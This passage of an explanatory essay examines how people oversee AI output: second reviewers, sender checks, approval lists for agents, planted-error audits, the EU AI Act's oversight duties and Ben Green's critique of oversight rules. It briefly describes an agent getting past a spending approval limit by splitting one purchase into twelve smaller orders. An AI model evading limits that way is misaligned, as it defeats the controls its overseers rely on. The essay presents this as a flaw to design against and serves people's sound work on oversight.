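It also matters whether people answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that experiments tend to favour process accountability. It has led, for example, to more thorough searches for information and better-calibrated probability estimates. It is also fairer to the analyst, who can control whether she opens the annual report but not whether the supplier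 goes bankrupt.

Those results may not carry over to offices. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of the experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think of a method they could defend to anyone. A company usually tells its staff the approved procedure. The analyst can then follow the checklist and stop thinking, even if nothing on it would reveal that a figure belongs to the whole group. Small changes in wording may also matter, since "help us to understand why you see things as you do" invites a different answer from "justify your views".

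Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that process accountability can become a ritual meant to deflect awkward questions. They also warn that outcome accountability may change which errors people make without making them better at telling good cases from bad ones. If a company punishes the analyst only for missed errors, she can protect herself by rejecting more correct summaries. A reasonable compromise is to ask her how she checked the summaries and to compare a sample of her decisions with the facts.

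### What a second signature adds

Many companies respond to errors by adding a senior reviewer, as Amazon's retail business did for AI-assisted code. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of errors, only 16% of errors get through (40% of 40%). But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, 49% get through (70% of 70%), which is more than the 40% that one careful reviewer would miss.

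| First reviewer catches | Second reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No second reviewer | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 16% |
| 30% | 60% | 28% |
| 30% | 30% | 49% |

In this example, sign-off does harm only if both people relax. If the senior reviewer still catches 60%, the result is at least as good as with one careful reviewer, even if the junior stops checking. If both relax equally, the second signature still helps unless each catches less than about 37%.

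The 16% is too low because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together the two would miss 25% of all the errors. Two people with the same training may also look in the same places and so miss the same errors.

In Skitka's second cockpit experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone. Across both crew sizes, crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives, or 54%. Two people who each followed wrong directives at that rate, checked independently and could each stop an error would have followed about 1.8 of the six. The gap fits the idea that partners relax, but it doesn't prove it, because the co-pilots had a second task and may have left decisions to the pilots. In an earlier experiment that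 Skitka cites, groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Knowing that a senior colleague will check the work could also make the first reviewer more careful. Lerner and Tetlock's evidence suggests this is most likely if the senior is well informed, cares about accuracy and hasn't revealed which answer she wants. It is least likely if she has 50 documents to sign in a morning and everybody knows she wants them cleared quickly. The effect of senior sign-off therefore depends on these conditions, and a company would have to measure what both reviewers catch before and after introducing it.

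An organisation can estimate how many errors two reviewers missed by having them record their findings before they see each other's notes. If each finds 12 errors in the same batch of documents and seven are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 12 ÷ 7, or about 21. Together they have found 17 different errors, so about four probably remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both may have overlooked the same hard ones. Keeping separate notes also stops the second reviewer from borrowing the first one's conclusion.

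### What the sender has checked

Many Microsoft employees complained that people left the checking of their work to whoever received it. Under a rule meant to prevent this, the sender checks the output before passing it on and writes down what she did and didn't check, with page numbers.

Some small firms already work like this because they have to. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. These workers rarely found drafting difficult and put more effort into "release work", the researchers' term for making an AI-assisted draft defensible before a client sees it. They checked drafts against the standards of their field, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and did some tasks without AI.

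In a small business, the person who uses the tool often also deals with the client, so she has few colleagues to pass the checking to. A larger company can partly recreate this by keeping the sender's name on the work until it reaches the final reader. The interviews are only modest evidence for this rule, because they record what people said about their habits and didn't measure how many errors their checks before release caught.

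A box marked "verified" would soon become a formality. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25 employees of a technology company about its internal search tool, which gave AI answers with links to sources. Thirteen never or rarely clicked the links. The sample is too small to generalise from, but someone who hadn't opened the links might still tick the box in good faith because the answer came with sources.

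People can also misremember what they checked. When the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues described their decisions, they often "remembered" cues that they had expected but that were not there. A page number is better than a general assurance, because the sender usually has to open the document to find it and the recipient can confirm it in seconds.

### Fewer decisions and shorter queues

People review approval prompts less carefully as the number of prompts grows, so a company can ask them to decide less often. It can list in advance the actions that need a person's approval, such as deleting data, spending more than a set sum, giving someone access or sending anything outside the company. People also approve the plan before work starts, and the agent does everything else within limits that software enforces. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 90 prompts uses 15 minutes,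 enough time to spend five minutes on each of three important decisions instead.

She would plausibly catch more dangers this way, but nobody has tested this by planting dangerous steps in plans. The rule also depends on a good list of actions that need approval. If only orders above £10,000 need it, an agent can spend £10,800 without approval by placing 12 orders of £900, so the limit has to apply to the total. An approved plan should specify when the agent must check back with a person, for example if it can't log in.

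Some work still needs a full review, but reviewers can receive too much of it to check properly. In the earlier example of a software team, the 15 reviewers could properly review only about 86 of the 310 weekly code changes at their old pace per line. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets push people to accept work routinely instead of scrutinising it carefully. Limiting the work each reviewer receives addresses that pressure. The team then has to find more reviewers, produce less or decide openly which changes, about 224 a week, will go without human review.

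Medicine has a precedent in the US federal rules that allow a laboratory worker who screens cervical smears to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The rules also forbid laboratories from using this number as a performance target. A company that caps reviews at 20 a day risks turning 20 into a quota. Developers can get round a cap on the number of changes by bundling several into one, so a limit on reviewing hours or lines of code would work better.

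### Finding out how much reviewers catch

A company can follow all these rules and still not know whether its reviewers notice errors. It can find out by planting some, as experimenters do. Somebody who isn't reviewing the work inserts known errors into ordinary outputs, counts how many the reviewers report and removes the rest before anyone acts on them. Staff should know that the company does this, but not when.

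If a team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its measured rate is 60%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. With 100 planted errors and the same measured rate, the range narrows to 50–69%. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to identify a team that catches almost nothing, but far too few to rank its members.

In a sample audit, the company picks finished outputs at random, including those nobody questioned, and has someone check them thoroughly against the original documents. Suppose an audit of 100 summaries finds errors in four. If reviewers caught and corrected the same share of real errors as planted ones, 60%, then those four are the 40% they missed, and the assistant originally got about ten summaries in 100 wrong. This estimate is rough, because with a sample of this size the error rate remaining after review could be anywhere from 2% to nearly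 10%. At 20 minutes per summary, the audit would take about 33 hours.

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. An audit can reveal unexpected kinds of error, but only if the auditor is more careful than the original reviewer and has access to evidence.

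Planted errors might also improve checking directly, because they make errors less rare. In the earlier calculation, a developer caught only 25% of dangerous commands when they made up one in 50. If planted commands raised the share to one in ten, then by the same formula she would catch about 54%, but she would also needlessly refuse roughly one in every 50 safe commands. She would also learn when she had missed a planted one. A real developer might respond less than this model predicts.

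Planting errors to test reviewers stops working as a measure if too much depends on the results. Tetlock and Mellers recall that managers at the food company H. J. Heinz once received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which cost the firm money. Reviewers with a bonus for catching planted errors would likewise learn to recognise which errors were planted. It is safer to use the results to change workloads and tools, and to ask people who missed an error what they could see at the time.

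### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act turns some of these rules into legal duties, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. They would usually not apply to an assistant that summarises a supplier's annual report.

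Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are likely to have others, such as confirmation bias.

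For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer's value depends heavily on their independence from the first.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

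These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard alone, since Skitka's training about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error. The provider also can't control how many cases an employer gives each overseer. Article 26's requirement that overseers have the necessary support could help, since someone who gets 20 seconds for each job applicant arguably lacks it. But the Act leaves much of this open. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for how well users understand a system, which would define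 "competence" more clearly.

Neither article requires a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. An employer could train its recruiters, give them authority to override the system and keep every log, and still not know whether they notice the system's mistakes.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examines 41 policies and finds that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make a questionable algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt it with less scrutiny and avoid answering for the harm that follows. The overseer may then take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

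A company might likewise refuse to let an agent run dangerous commands unsupervised, but agree once it hears that a person approves each one. If that person catches only one danger in 20, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 or more prompts, the risk would be almost as high as with no supervision.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then get to review and approve the case. This is stricter than the AI Act, which requires awareness and competence. Before adopting an algorithm, a private company could choose to gather the same kind of evidence by testing whether its reviewers catch planted errors.

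A defender of oversight rules can reply that people are able to catch AI errors in some tasks. No one in the small maze study accepted a wrong exit when the interface made the error obvious, and the analyst can compare a figure with an annual report. Green himself accepts that human oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it were effective. The disagreement is then about which tasks people can oversee effectively, and tests can help settle it.

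Robodebt shows that the kind of oversight matters too. A clerk's signature on each debt letter would only have made an unlawful scheme look more careful. A rule requiring clerks to obtain the person's payslips before sending a letter would have prevented most of the false debts, even if the clerks were as prone to automation bias as anyone else.

Keeping a person in the process can also be worthwhile even if she catches few errors, because someone who has wrongly lost a benefit needs an official who can listen and reverse the decision. This is a good argument for appeals, but it doesn't justify counting that official as a safeguard against errors that nobody reports. Many people won't appeal, and some won't know the decision was wrong.

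Defenders can add that, besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test for accuracy and use suitable data. That weakens the charge that human oversight serves as cover for a flawed system, at least where regulators enforce these other duties. Green's alternative could also become a formality if an agency commissions a flattering study and holds a public consultation that few people notice.

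His argument is strongest where an organisation cites human review as its reason for accepting a risk. A bank that does this should be able to say what share of planted errors its loan officers catch. If they catch 5%, the bank should assume that nobody is reviewing the decisions when it decides whether to use the system.
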